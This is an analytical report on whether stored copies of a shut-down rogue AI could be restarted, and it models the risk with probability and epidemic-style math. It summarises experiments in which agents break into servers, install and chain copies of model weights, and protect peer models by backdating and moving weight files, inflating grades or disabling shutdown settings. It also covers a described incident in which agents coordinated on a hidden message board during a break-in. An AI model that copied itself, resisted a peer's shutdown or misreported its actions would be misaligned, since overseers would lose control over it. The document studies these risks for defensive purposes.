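But even an unpopular model can have many holders. A model with 150 downloads might be on 150 disks, or it might be on three. *The ATOM Report* (2026) points out that bots and repeated downloads inflate the counts and that a single download can supply a large installation, so download counts are a poor measure of how many copies are in use.

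People could check what they had with Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, which compares a sample of a model with fingerprints of known models. For a typical seven-billion-parameter model, it reads 100 to 300 MB and takes about two minutes. In a test on 15 public models, it found the right parent in all 13 cases that had one, and made no false matches. A fingerprint takes up about 1.5 MB and does not contain the full weights, so a government could publish one for a rogue AI without publishing the AI. The tool helps only people who think to check, and it cannot recognise a model that somebody trained on another model's answers. A skilled forger might also evade it.

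An accidental restart could happen without any download. A company that found a rogue AI on one of its servers would normally wipe the machine and restore it from a backup. If the backup dated from after the break-in, it would bring back the agent's software and notes along with the weights. Engineers who clean up after ordinary malware look for a backup older than the break-in, but to do so they have to know when the break-in began.

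## AI systems that could restart other copies

An AI agent working on a server that holds a rogue AI's weights could find them, recognise them and start them on purpose, without human help. An engineer who restores an infected backup, by contrast, does not know what is in it. The likelihood of an agent restarting a copy depends on whether it can get the copy running on some machine (its capability) and whether it would try to do so without being instructed (its propensity).

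Saving a copy is different from running it. An agent saves a copy by moving the weights to a place where nobody is about to delete them, but the saved copy is an inert file. To run it, the agent has to load the weights and give the new agent a scaffold and a task. Most of the evidence that AI systems protect each other without being asked is about saving copies.

### Installing and starting a model

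The best evidence on capability comes from experiments by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, who divided the job into eight milestones. For the first four, the agent had to break in by finding the web application on the target server, getting a login, connecting with it and gaining full control. For the other four, it had to copy the model by finding the weights, getting them onto the new machine, starting the inference software and getting an answer from the model. The researchers prompted the agent to do all of this at the start of each run, and a run succeeded only if the new copy answered.

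The counts for the last three milestones show how often agents that could save a copy could also run it. They exclude runs where the agent refused.

| Agent | Runs | Weights on the new machine | Inference software started | Model answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 34 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
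| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 27 | 16 | 16 (33%) |

Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, got the weights onto the new machine in 86% of its runs but had a working model at the end of only 16%. Opus 4.6, released three months later, usually managed both. The Claude models were installing Qwen's weights, while the Qwen models were copying their own. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on one graphics card, succeeded in 33% of its runs, the same rate as OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

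Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could go beyond answering prompts and work as an agent by itself. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single prompt. The agent broke into the second machine, installed its weights and scaffold there, copied over the prompt and launched a new agent. That agent did the same to the third machine, and the next one to the fourth. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the experimenters stopped the chain. At each step, the agent did everything a restart requires without human help.

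One successful chain does not show how often such chains work. If each of the three steps succeeded one time in three, all of them would succeed on the first attempt about 4% of the time, though an agent could try again after a failure. In another set of trials, the agent's helper had to launch the next agent itself. The larger Qwen model did so in 2 of 32 runs and a smaller one in 1 of 16.

The targets in these tests were also deliberately weak, with login details stored in places where real web applications rarely keep them. The prompt named the target, so the agents never had to search the internet for a vulnerable machine with suitable graphics cards. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

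An agent that wants to restart a stored copy may not have to break into a machine, however, because it can rent one if it has money or a company account. Once Qwen3.6-27B had full control of a target, it produced a working copy in 16 of 28 runs (57%), and Opus 4.6 did so in 29 of 35 (83%). Air and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a 32-billion-parameter model had direct access to the target from the start and copied itself in 70% of trials. When their own agents failed late in a run, it was usually because a transfer timed out or the task was too long for the model's working memory, and a scaffold built for longer runs could fix both problems.

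These skills matter even if no AI wants to restart another, because a person can ask an agent to do it. A devoted user who has the weights but cannot get the inference software to work could have an agent install it. Some agents would refuse, but refusals in these experiments were unreliable. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, Opus 4.6 in 4 of 40, and one of the smaller Qwen models in none of 31. Those prompts asked for a break-in, whereas a request to install a model on the user's own computer would look like routine technical support.

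### A public repository as the store

Most of the successful agents copied the weights from the machine they were already on. A few worked out, without any suggestion from the experimenters, that the model was publicly available, and downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead. The experimenters saw this most often with Opus 4.6.

An agent that can download and run a model doesn't need to carry or hide a copy. If a rogue AI ran on a public model, or if somebody had uploaded its weights under another name, a surviving agent could remember the name and download the file on the next machine it reached. Even if defenders wiped every disk the agent had used, it could still download another copy.

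The experimenters had told the agents to install a model, though, so the agents chose only where to get it. A rogue AI with secret weights could not be restarted this way unless somebody published the weights. The agent restarting it would also have to be running already and find a machine with enough memory.

Where the route was open, a complete break-in and installation took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues compare this with a 2024 estimate that companies typically take 10 days to notice an intruder.

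### Would an agent save another AI unasked?

AI systems have become better at replicating themselves, but there is no matching evidence that they try to do so unprompted. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but reported no spontaneous attempts. Other researchers have seen attempts under special conditions. After researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, it tried to copy its own weights out in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

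Those models were trying to save themselves. An AI that defenders have shut down can't do that, so it would need another AI to act for it. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for this tendency, which they call peer-preservation.

#### The experiments

In two of the scenarios, an agent at a fictional company called OpenBrain had to help with server maintenance because one server was about to go out of service. In the first, the agent was told to move only files changed in 2025 or later to a second server. In the other, it was told to clear the disk. The files included the weights of another AI agent, last changed in 2024, so following the instructions in either scenario would have meant losing those weights.

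The agent also had a memory file about its past dealings with the other agent. According to this file, the two had played 47 rounds of games that test cooperation, and the other agent had earned a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Nobody told the agent to protect the other agent.

Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Pro moved the other agent's weights to the second server in 97% of trials in the condition where it did so most often. In other scenarios, the agent had to grade its peer, and a low grade would lead to the peer's shutdown. Some models inflated the grade or switched off the shutdown setting. Gemini 3 Flash switched off the setting for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials. All eight models protected peers in some way, even peers that had treated them badly, but they did more for those they had reason to trust.

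Potter and colleagues compared the rate of grade inflation with a baseline, the same model's rate when nobody had mentioned a shutdown. The rate for moving weights has no such baseline and is only the share of runs in which the file reached the second server. A careful administrator might well back up any 820 GB file before wiping a disk.

The effect of trust suggests that prudence isn't the whole explanation, since backing up an unfriendly agent's weights would be just as prudent. A transcript in the team's follow-up study, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, provides more direct evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the date on the weights to meet the rule for transfer, moved them, and then told the user it had done so because of the high trust score. In a second transcript, where the task was to clear the disk, the same model called the weights critical and looked for a safe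 place to put them, which is closer to what a cautious administrator would do.

#### How artificial the settings were

The models may have been role-playing, since a file labelled with a colleague's name and due for deletion, next to a memory of how trustworthy that colleague was, resembles the start of a rescue story. Potter and colleagues list this among the possible explanations, along with patterns learned from training data, an idea of harm that safety training had made too broad, and a real preference for keeping other models in existence. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the researchers do not know which is correct.

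The wording of a prompt can also produce this kind of behaviour. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research on models that schemed to avoid shutdown. The scheming almost vanished when the researchers removed language stressing the importance of achieving the goal. Song said that her team's prompts contained no such language. The prompts did encourage the agent to act on its own judgment, with instructions to develop a coherent plan, keep working without asking for clarification, and assume that it needed no permission for the task.

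Song argues that the practical consequences are the same whatever the explanation. This is true for a single file, because a model that is only role-playing the rescue of another model still moves the weights. The explanation matters more for predicting how models would behave in other situations. An agent that finds an unlabelled file on an old disk sees no trust score and no countdown to deletion. If the behaviour depends on such cues, it may not appear there.

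#### Repeating the experiments

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a forum post from later in 2026, reports an independent replication with five of the models, using 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and level of trust. Most results pointed in the same direction as the originals, and models again did more for trusted peers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with an unchanged set-up, so the 99.7% figure may not describe the model that Google now provides under that name.

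The replication also compared AI peers with people. In one version, a low grade would get an AI agent shut down, and in the other, a human employee would lose their job. Across four models, the agents protected the human about as much as the AI, which counts against the idea that AI systems are loyal to their own kind. In one test from the follow-up by Potter's team, the second server had room for either a trusted AI's weights or a trusted person's documents, but not both. Some agents saved both by moving the company's own backup to make room.

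An agent that is generally reluctant to let others come to harm could save a rogue AI's weights, but it could also hesitate to start an AI that had hurt people. None of these experiments tested that choice, because the peers had poor grades or old files and none had attacked anyone.

In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 protected a peer, its written reasoning both acknowledged that this conflicted with its instructions and gave a justification. A language model classified the reasoning, so the exact figure may be inaccurate.

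Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, openly refused to carry out tasks that would shut down a peer and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. Yang tested four models in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* and found that some complied fully with the shutdown. Defenders who used AI agents to clean infected disks would create a situation much like the disk-clearing scenario, and their choice of model could determine whether a copy survived.

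### From a saved copy to a running one

No model in the peer-preservation experiments is reported to have started the copy it saved. The experiments were unlikely to show this, because a run counted as a rescue as soon as the weights were on the second server. In both published transcripts, the agent then deletes the originals and reports that its work is done, without trying to load the copied weights.

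In the most realistic version of the experiment, Potter's team gave the agents ordinary command-line tools and real connections between two servers. A real file of weights would have been too expensive, so the team used a dummy file with no model to load and made the tools report a false size. In 16 of the 400 runs, agents inspected the file closely and found that it was almost all zeros. In two of those runs, the agent also found the script that faked the size.

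An agent that saves a copy of a model could have several reasons not to run it. It may have wanted only to keep the copy safe, it may lack the graphics cards to run it, or it may have no task that a second model would help with. Researchers could separate these reasons by giving an agent real weights and a machine able to run them, without instructing it to do so, and observing whether it runs them. The test would have to use a harmless model, but it would measure the step that matters most for a restart.

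The rescued weights also stayed on the company's servers, and in both transcripts the agent told the user where it had put them. A person reading the message could have deleted the copy. An agent trying to bring back a hunted AI would have to hide the file as well as save it.

#### Agents told to keep a service running

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, came closer to testing whether an agent would start copies without a direct order. They told each agent that it was running as a service on a computer cluster and had to keep the service available. An automatic process then kept shutting down instances of the service to free up resources. They had told the agent to take "appropriate measures" if this happened, but had not mentioned making copies.

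Of the 21 model variants tested, 18 launched at least one new instance in at least some of their trials, and six of those did so in every trial. Most added instances to the group that was already being cut back, where the automatic process could remove them again. Only seven variants solved the problem by creating a separate group that the process could not reach. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most often, in 70% of trials.

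Some agents did more than the task required. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already created a separate group when it saw that the original group was still shrinking. It took this as a sign of failure and created another one. Gemini 2.5 Flash launched more surplus instances than any other model.

In a command log that Liu and colleagues published, the agent launched the new instance from a stored package of the service's software. Restarting a stored AI would also mean turning inactive files into a running program. But the agent had good reason to think its employer wanted the new instance, and the package was already set up to run on that cluster. The experiment doesn't show that an agent would look for an unfamiliar set of weights and build a working system around it.

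An AI agent could restart a rogue AI without having any sympathy for it. After a large shutdown, companies would want their services back quickly and might give the job to AI agents. An agent told to restore everything that had been running on a server could restore the rogue AI too, if nobody had told it which program to leave off. Most of the models that Liu and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025, and current models might be better both at restoring services and at noticing a suspicious one.

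### Unauthorised agents inside AI companies

An AI company is the easiest place for one AI to start another. The weights, the inference software and the graphics cards are already there, and agents that help with research may have permission to launch jobs. Agents with that permission would not need to break into a server or pay for one.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that works on its own when no person has approved it or knows about it. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected the robustness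 of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

METR acknowledges that companies could withdraw from the assessment without anyone announcing it, and could remove non-public information about themselves. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

The finding applies only indirectly to stored copies. An agent able to start an unauthorised group of agents could in principle start them from an archived model, but METR did not ask whether an agent would choose an old or dangerous model over the one it was already running on. It seems an agent would usually have little reason to, because a newer model would be more useful for most purposes, as it would be for a criminal. An agent might still prefer the old model if it shared that model's aims or had a message from it asking for help.

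#### Cooperation in the Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no such message, but they cooperated on a scale nobody had planned. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents on the secret message board ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the others. Some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing an answer they were not supposed to see.

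The board also let a project outlast the agent that began it. About ten hours after one agent had set it up, another arrived with the same task. The first agent gave the newcomer a dossier of its research, and the newcomer then coordinated hundreds of others. While it was active, the newcomer sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. A model restarted from its weights alone would lack the kind of knowledge in that dossier, but any other agents still running could supply it within minutes.

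One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to deceive people, according to passages quoted in a forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

The agents cooperated mainly because they wanted to pass the same test. An agent with a useful discovery could help hundreds of others that were stuck, and they could help it in return. A stored copy has nothing to trade until somebody starts it. The incident is therefore much better evidence that running agents will help each other than that they would restart a stored copy.

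The agents also had an opportunity to start other models, because they got deep into the systems of Hugging Face, which stores millions of them. OpenAI lists what the agents achieved there: they ran code on 41 production machines, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The list does not include starting a model. This is weak evidence about their inclinations, because they were looking for clues about how their test was scored and had no obvious use for another model.

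#### How the behaviour came back

The nearest thing to a restart in this incident had happened a few days earlier, when people at OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Agents in an earlier run of the same test had taken control of Artifactory, the shared software service, and overloaded it until it failed on July 4. The next day OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It blocked the weaknesses it had found before resuming the tests.

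By July 8, agents had found a different way to leave messages in Artifactory and had a new board. They were running on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained while agents were using the earlier board. Some of what made the trouble possible may therefore have been in the model's weights, which changing passwords would not alter. The incident response managers did not yet know how important the messages between agents were. OpenAI had cleaned up the service and then restarted the same model because it routinely ran tests.

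#### Asking an AI to investigate

The investigators had too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Most of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the break-in. A footnote quoted in the forum discussion describes an agent under investigation that submitted a malicious change to a private project and gave the change an innocent-looking description. The first AI analyst did not clearly describe this as malicious and deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have made the change sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved it. The investigators saw no sign that either analyst had misled them on purpose.

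An analyst this lenient could overlook a restart even if it would never carry one out. For example, it might find that an agent had loaded an archived model overnight and record this as a routine job that a colleague had approved. Defenders would reduce the risk by having several unrelated models check each other's work, though Potter and colleagues saw some peer-preservation in models from every developer they tested.

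OpenAI reports that it encrypted the stored weights of the research model behind most of the break-in, and even the outside investigators could not question the model. An agent that got into the archive could still copy the encrypted file to another server, but it would need the key to run the model.

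## Whether stored copies matter without willing people or running copies

An encrypted copy is harmless in the hands of anyone who lacks the key. It is tempting to think nearly the same of a readable copy that nobody wants to start, and to conclude that once defenders have stopped every running copy of a rogue AI, they can forget about the disks. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Stored copies cannot act.
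2. So a person, a trigger or a running AI has to start them.
3. Few people or AI systems would.
4. Defenders would stop most of the copies that somebody did start.
5. So the danger from stored copies is small.

Much of this argument is right, but a few willing holders among thousands can make a restart likely, and stopping most restarted copies is not enough if one that isn't stopped can multiply. Nobody has measured the numbers that determine how much this matters, so the inputs to all the calculations below are illustrative.

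### Files that stay asleep

Unlike stored weights, many dormant things in nature become active by themselves. In people with HIV, for example, drugs stop the virus from multiplying but leave a reservoir of immune cells that carry it without producing it. *Predicting the outcomes of treatment to eradicate the latent reservoir for HIV-1* (Hill, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2014) estimates that about 57 of these cells become active each day, which is why the infection usually returns within weeks of a patient stopping treatment.

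*A branching process model for dormancy and seed banks* (2020) describes populations whose members can become dormant, as some organisms do by forming spores. At each step, a dormant individual wakes with one fixed probability, dies with another, and otherwise stays dormant. A stored AI copy left to itself has zero probability of waking. But an AI has the advantage that it can save its weights to a disk and keep running, whereas an individual in the model stops being active when it becomes dormant.

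Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, make the same distinction when they define a population of AI agents. They count only active systems that can help add more such systems. Copying weights or restarting a system adds to the population only if it results in another system of this kind. This definition excludes copies stored on disks, even a thousand of them, and a copy that only answers an investigator's questions on an isolated machine.

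The second premise lists a person, a trigger and a running AI as the things that could restart a stored copy. This list looks complete, as long as "a person" includes people who restart a copy by accident, not just those who do it willingly.

### A small chance for each of many holders

Suppose each of *N* holders has a probability *p* of restarting a copy in a given year, and they decide independently. The chance that one particular holder does nothing is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them do nothing is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one of them restarts a copy is therefore

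1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose 10,000 people hold copies, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of restarting one in any given year. Each holder is 99.99% likely to leave the file alone for ten years. Together, though, they average 0.1 restarts a year, which gives a 63% chance of at least one restart in ten years. A much smaller group of determined people is more dangerous. If ten holders each have a 10% chance of restarting a copy in a given year, the chance of at least one restart that year is 65%.

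When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *N* times *p*, the expected number of restarts, and hardly at all on how willingness is distributed among the holders. If 9,999 of the 10,000 holders would never restart the copy and the last one has a 10% chance of doing so each year, the expected number is still 0.1 a year and the ten-year chance is 65%. The risk is no lower than if the same willingness were spread evenly across all 10,000 holders.

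The campaign for GPT-4o, the economics of crime and the habits of hobbyists all suggest that *p* is tiny for almost everyone, but they don't give a figure. A long period without restarts wouldn't give one either, because with an average of 0.1 restarts a year, there is a 37% chance of none in ten years.

*N* also has to be the number of people who decide whether to restart a copy, which may be far below the number of disks. If one company stores 900 of a thousand disks and leaves the decision to a single manager, those 900 disks add one to *N*.

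The assumption of independence is the most doubtful part of the calculation. Holders read the same news and use the same software, so whatever influences one may influence others. A free program that made restarting easy could prompt many attempts in the same week, and a well-publicised prison sentence could deter nearly all of them. Suppose the only restarts come from an event that happens on average once in a hundred years and leads ten holders to restart their copies at once. The average is still 0.1 restarts a year, but because they come ten at a time, the chance of any restart in ten years falls from 63% to about 10%.

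### Well-meaning holders who misjudge the risk

Even a careful, well-meaning holder could restart a dangerous AI. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that if any one member of a group can take a harmful step alone, the step will be taken too often, even when all the members want the best for everyone. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

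In their model, an action has a true value, and each person sees that value plus a random error. Each person acts only if the action looks beneficial. If it is harmful, most people will see that, but anyone who overestimates its value by enough will go ahead. A larger group is more likely to include such a person, even if its members are accurate on average.

One real example of a bad outcome began with Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits before him, yet there were still virtually none in the wild. Because rabbits multiply, his decision alone was enough to change that.

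How strong the curse is depends on how obvious the harm is. Bostrom and colleagues consider an action whose harm equals one standard deviation of people's errors, so that it is about as large as a typical mistake. One person would wrongly approve of it 16% of the time, and among four people the chance that somebody acts is already about 50%. The same formula gives these results for larger groups and for clearer harm:

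| Harm, in standard deviations of error | One holder misjudges it | At least one of 10 | At least one of 1,000 | At least one of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 82% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.3% | 74% | almost 100% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 3% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.0003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

If everyone could see that restarting the AI would be a disaster, the curse would nearly vanish, even with 10,000 holders. This somewhat supports the claim that few would restart it. But the bottom rows rely on errors following a normal distribution, in which huge mistakes are extremely rare. People make them more often than that, particularly when somebody has misled them. A holder whom the AI befriended before the shutdown might make a mistake that no amount of public evidence would correct.

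Sensible holders could allow for the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where an experienced bidder offers less than their own estimate because the winner is usually the person who has overestimated the most. A holder should ask what the restart would be worth if everyone else with a copy had decided against it. In their worked example, each person should act only if the apparent benefit is at least 0.54 standard deviations when there are two people, or 1 when there are four. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that agents who understand their situation are less affected by the curse, and objects that people discuss it as though it affected agents of any kind.

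That correction is fair, but it offers little reassurance here because holders need a rough idea of how many others have the file to make the adjustment. Someone who believes they own the last surviving copy will see no reason to make it. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do the full calculation and suggest simpler rules, such as acting only if a majority of those able to act would probably approve.

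The main objection Bostrom and colleagues consider is that a rule of conformity would have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access presumably thought that nobody should leak them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. The objection would still appeal to someone who holds a stored copy and thinks the government lied about the AI, and that person could easily take Ellsberg as a model.

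The curse applies to people who misjudge the harm, so it doesn't cover criminals who restart an AI for money knowing that it will hurt others. They still count towards *N* and *p*, but no evidence about the harm will lower their *p*.

### What happens after a restart

A newly restarted copy is in a weak position because it has not embedded itself in any infrastructure. Gruetzemacher sorts hostile AI systems by their capability and by how deeply embedded they are. A restarted copy with low capability would be a "nuisance rogue", which can do significant harm but can be contained without serious difficulty. A very capable one would be in a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which it still depends on machines that defenders can identify.

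Whether it gets out of that position depends on how fast copies are made and removed. Biologists describe such processes with a birth-death model, and the simplest version uses two rates. Each running copy makes new copies at a rate *b*. Defenders, unpaid bills and crashes remove each copy at a rate *d*. On average, a copy lasts for a time 1/*d* and makes *b*/*d* new copies in that time. *Winter is coming*, a paper on seasonal epidemics, calls the equivalent of *b*/*d* for an infection its basic reproduction ratio.

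To find the chance that a restart comes to nothing, let *x* be the probability that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The next thing to happen to that copy is either its removal, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or the start of a second copy, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*). Removal ends the line. After a second copy has started, both lines have to end, which happens with probability *x*². So

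*x* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *x*² · *b*/(*b* + *d*)

The equation has two solutions, *x* = 1 and *x* = *d*/*b*. If *b* is no greater than *d*, the probability of dying out is 1, so every outbreak ends. If *b* is greater than *d*, an outbreak from one restart dies out with probability *d*/*b*. *Emergence failure of early epidemics* credits this result to Kendall.

When *b* is smaller than *d*, the first copy makes *b*/*d* others on average, and each of those starts an outbreak of the same average size. The average size of an outbreak is therefore 1/(1 − *b*/*d*) copies, counting the first. Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009), in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, use the same formula for animal diseases that infect people but spread poorly among them. When *b* equals *d*, every outbreak still ends, but the average size is infinite.

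The last column of this table combines these results with the 10,000 holders who produce 0.1 restarts a year.

| *b*/*d* | Chance that one restart lasts | Average total copies | Chance of a lasting return in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 20% | no limit | 18% |
| 2 | 50% | no limit | 39% |
| 4 | 75% | no limit | 53% |

When *b*/*d* is 1.25, defenders stop four out of five restarts, but the chance of a lasting return within ten years is still 18%. When the ratio is 0.8, that chance is zero, no matter how many holders there are or how keen they are. Whether *b* is above or below *d* therefore matters more than anything about the holders.

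When each copy makes an average of 0.8 new copies, outbreaks average five copies in total. In 56% of outbreaks, defenders remove the first copy before it has made another, but about 1.5% reach at least 50 copies before they end.

Several restarts at once are harder to stop. If ten holders restart copies in the same week and *b*/*d* is 1.25, the chance that all ten lines die out is 0.8^10, or 11%. *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology* (Hartfield and Alizon, 2013) gives a rule of thumb for diseases that about 1/log(*R*₀) simultaneous cases are enough to make dying out by chance unlikely, where *R*₀ corresponds to *b*/*d*. At a ratio of 1.25, this is between four and five copies. The rule is rough, since four copies would still all die out 41% of the time.

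### Who is winning the race?

Qu and colleagues write in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that a line of self-copying agents can persist when its spawn rate exceeds its takedown rate, which is the same condition as *b* > *d*. In the birth-death model, a line that starts from a single copy can still die out by chance when this condition holds. For Qu and colleagues, *b* also depends on money, because their agents buy new servers once they have saved enough.

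The AI in the profit calculation earned $150,000 a month and spent $63,000 on computing. If starting another copy requires a $63,000 deposit, the monthly surplus of $87,000 pays for about 1.4 new copies. The population can then persist only if copies survive for more than about 22 days on average. Police who acted quickly might stop a copy sooner, and an AI that ran on stolen machines would not have to save for a deposit.

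Futurism quotes Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, who thinks we are close to the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. If Ladish is right, defenders would never reach the stage where only stored copies were left to worry about.

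A completed shutdown is evidence about *b* and *d*. If defenders have brought a running population down to zero, they must have removed copies faster than new ones appeared, at least towards the end. A copy that somebody starts the next day under the same restrictions faces the same odds as the copies defenders just removed. This is the best argument that defenders would stop most restarts.

It weakens as conditions change. Cutting off networks and data centres might hold *b*/*d* at 0.5, and reopening them might let it rise to 1.25. Gruetzemacher warns against lifting containment too early because of this danger. A better scaffold or a generous backer would also raise *b*. But companies would have fixed many of the security holes that the AI used the first time.

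The rates could also change during an outbreak. If defenders take a week on average to remove a copy and *b*/*d* is 1.25, an outbreak that survives its early days would need roughly five months to reach 1,000 copies. In that time, people who have already dealt with one rogue AI would presumably start removing copies faster. In the table, a "lasting" return is one that would last if the rates stayed the same.

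A long run of failed restarts would not rule out a later success. In the model used by Arinaminpathy and McLean, a virus that hardly spreads among people can adapt in several steps until it does. In one simulated series where only the last step made much difference, 6,173 introductions failed before one took off. Just 0.16% of the outbreaks had infected more than two people, so there was almost no warning. They also calculate that 100 failures in a row would be unsurprising even if each attempt had about a 0.7% chance of success, and no number of failures would show that the chance is zero.

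The comparison is weaker for AI because stored weights do not mutate, but the people around them can learn. If a holder's first attempt fails because the agent runs out of money in a week, the next attempt may start with more money, which would give it a different *b*.

### Copies that help each other

In the birth-death model, copies work alone. But agents that cooperate may break into new machines more easily, in which case *b* rises with population size. Ecologists see the same pattern in animals that do better in groups. In its stronger form, called the strong Allee effect, a population grows only above a certain size and shrinks below it.

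Crawley and Tanaka model this for AI agents. In their model, all the agents work together on one attempt at a time to gain more computing power. Each success adds a fixed number of new agents for each existing one, and the population loses a fixed share of its agents during every attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If a population loses 10% of its agents per attempt and a success adds 50%, it needs to succeed more than 20% of the time to grow.

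They then assume that a larger group explores more routes and shares what it finds, so its chance of success rises slowly with its size. In their main example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, and each doubling of the group cuts its chance of failure by about 2.4%. The group reaches the required 20% at about 463 agents, so a group of 500 would grow, while a group of 16 identical agents would shrink.

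This favours the defenders, because somebody who restarts one copy starts with a population of one. Someone with a small model would have to rent about 463 graphics cards to begin above the threshold. At October's price of $2.74 per card per hour, that would cost about $913,000 for 30 days. Many agents could instead share one loaded copy, but then shutting down that copy would stop them all.

The figure of 463 depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling cuts the chance of failure by 2.4%. If each doubling cut it by about 7%, the threshold would be 52. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not claim that it predicts real numbers. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published results for hacking-related tasks cover groups of at most 16.

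In this model, an agent can add to the population by recruiting an AI system that is already running, as agents did in the Hugging Face incident. If many unrelated agents are running, a single restarted copy might therefore be able to recruit some of them.

### A copy that never multiplies

A population that dies out can still do damage first. The expected harm per year is roughly the number of restarts per year, times the average number of copies in each outbreak, times the harm each copy does. With 0.1 restarts a year and five copies per outbreak, there would be an average of half a copy a year. If each copy steals $150,000, the expected loss is $75,000 a year, which is trivial for a government. The expected harm would be much larger if one copy could help somebody make a biological weapon.

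A sufficiently capable AI might not need to multiply. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which AI researchers and former government officials faced an AI that had openly gone rogue. They took a few months to unplug all the servers internationally, and by then a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed afterwards that they had lost.

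The exercise is weak evidence, since the players decided among themselves what a superintelligence could do. The AI was also still running, so nobody had to restart it. But if the players were right about its abilities, a restart would be just as serious, and comparing *b* with *d* would be irrelevant. Qu and colleagues similarly argue that self-sustaining agents could matter even if they were rare, as early malware did.

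The danger is therefore small if the AI has modest ability and defenders remove copies faster than new ones appear. But even one restart in a thousand years might be too many if the AI could cause a catastrophe by itself.

### A return after many quiet years

HIV research also offers a way to estimate whether an infection will return. Hill and colleagues estimate how many dormant cells would ever wake and re-establish the infection. They multiply the rate at which the cells wake by the chance that a woken cell re-establishes the infection, which they put at 6.9%, then divide by the rate at which the reservoir of dormant cells decays. The expected number is about 7,600 for an untreated reservoir. The chance of a cure is *e* to the power of minus that number, so drugs would have to shrink the reservoir about 10,000-fold for half the patients to be cured.

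The same formula works for stored copies, with people's decisions in place of waking cells. If people restart copies 0.1 times a year and each restart has a 20% chance of lasting, the expected number of lasting returns is 0.02 a year. If holders also lose or wipe 5% of the copies each year, the expected total over all time is 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, and the AI has a 33% chance of ever making a lasting return. If the copies never disappear and the rates never change, a lasting return is certain eventually.

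The return could come very late. Hill and colleagues find that when the reservoir of HIV-infected cells is large, cells reactivate so often that the infection returns quickly and at much the same time in everyone. When it is small, most of the delay is spent waiting for a cell that restarts the infection, and identical patients can relapse at very different times. Two patients in Boston whose reservoirs had shrunk at least 1,000-fold after transplants relapsed about three and eight months after they stopped treatment. A child in Mississippi reportedly went 27 months without treatment before relapsing.

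Stored copies would almost certainly behave like the small reservoir. At 0.02 lasting returns a year, the average wait for one is 50 years, but there is a 2% chance of one in the first year. A government that had seen nothing for 20 years could not tell from that whether it was safe or had been lucky.

### With and without running copies

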